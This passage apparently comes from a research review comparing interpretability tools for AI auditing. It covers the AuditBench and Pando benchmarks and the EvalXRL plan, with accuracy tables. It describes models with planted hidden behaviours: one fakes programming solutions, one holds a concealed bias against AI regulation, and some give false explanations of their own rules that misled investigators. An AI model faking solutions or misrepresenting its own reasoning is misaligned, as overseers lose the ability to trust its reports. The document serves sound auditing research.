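| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

Honesty steering changes a model's activations to try to make its answers more honest. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads. This supports the idea that a tool can do harm, but Rachum and colleagues' hypothesis is about true explanations, and these confessions were false.

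Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator. They found several reasons for it. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for text completion, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. Noisy results distracted it from questions that would have worked. It also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activations into features that people can label. In a model that faked programming solutions, it found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

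The same tool worked better on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Its features led the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, on the hardest models to investigate, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with only one way of planting faults could therefore be misleading about which tools help.

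In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and price. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's 100 decisions, with or without a tool's results, and tried to predict the other 90. The table shows its average accuracy.

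| Extra information | No learned explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any tool that examined its network. Otherwise, gradient-based methods helped modestly, while the other internal tools made little difference. The drop from 75.0% to 73.1% with false explanations is small enough to be due to chance. But investigators who received false explanations named the false rule's inputs more often than expected by chance, so the explanations misled them.

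Zhong and colleagues found that the tools differed because RelP's scores depended mostly on whether the model's rule used a piece of information, while several other tools' scores depended more on which piece it was. Even RelP helped more with identifying the relevant information than with improving predictions, because the investigator still had to work out the exact thresholds. Similarly, a coder in EvalXRL could identify that an agent undervalues distant rewards but not which setting to change.

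Both benchmarks used artificial hidden behaviours and rules, and the investigators had to describe or predict a model instead of repairing it. The results may not apply to small reinforcement learning agents, but they affect how to interpret an EvalXRL score. Rachum and colleagues intend to give the coder few tools besides a command line and the chosen method's dossier, to minimise the effect of the coder's own abilities on the comparison. In *AuditBench*, text completion helped only when a second model did much of the work of using it. A method could therefore score badly in EvalXRL because the coder hardly used it. The plan already includes counting the coder's tool calls, and counting calls to the explanation method separately would help distinguish an unused method from an unhelpful one.
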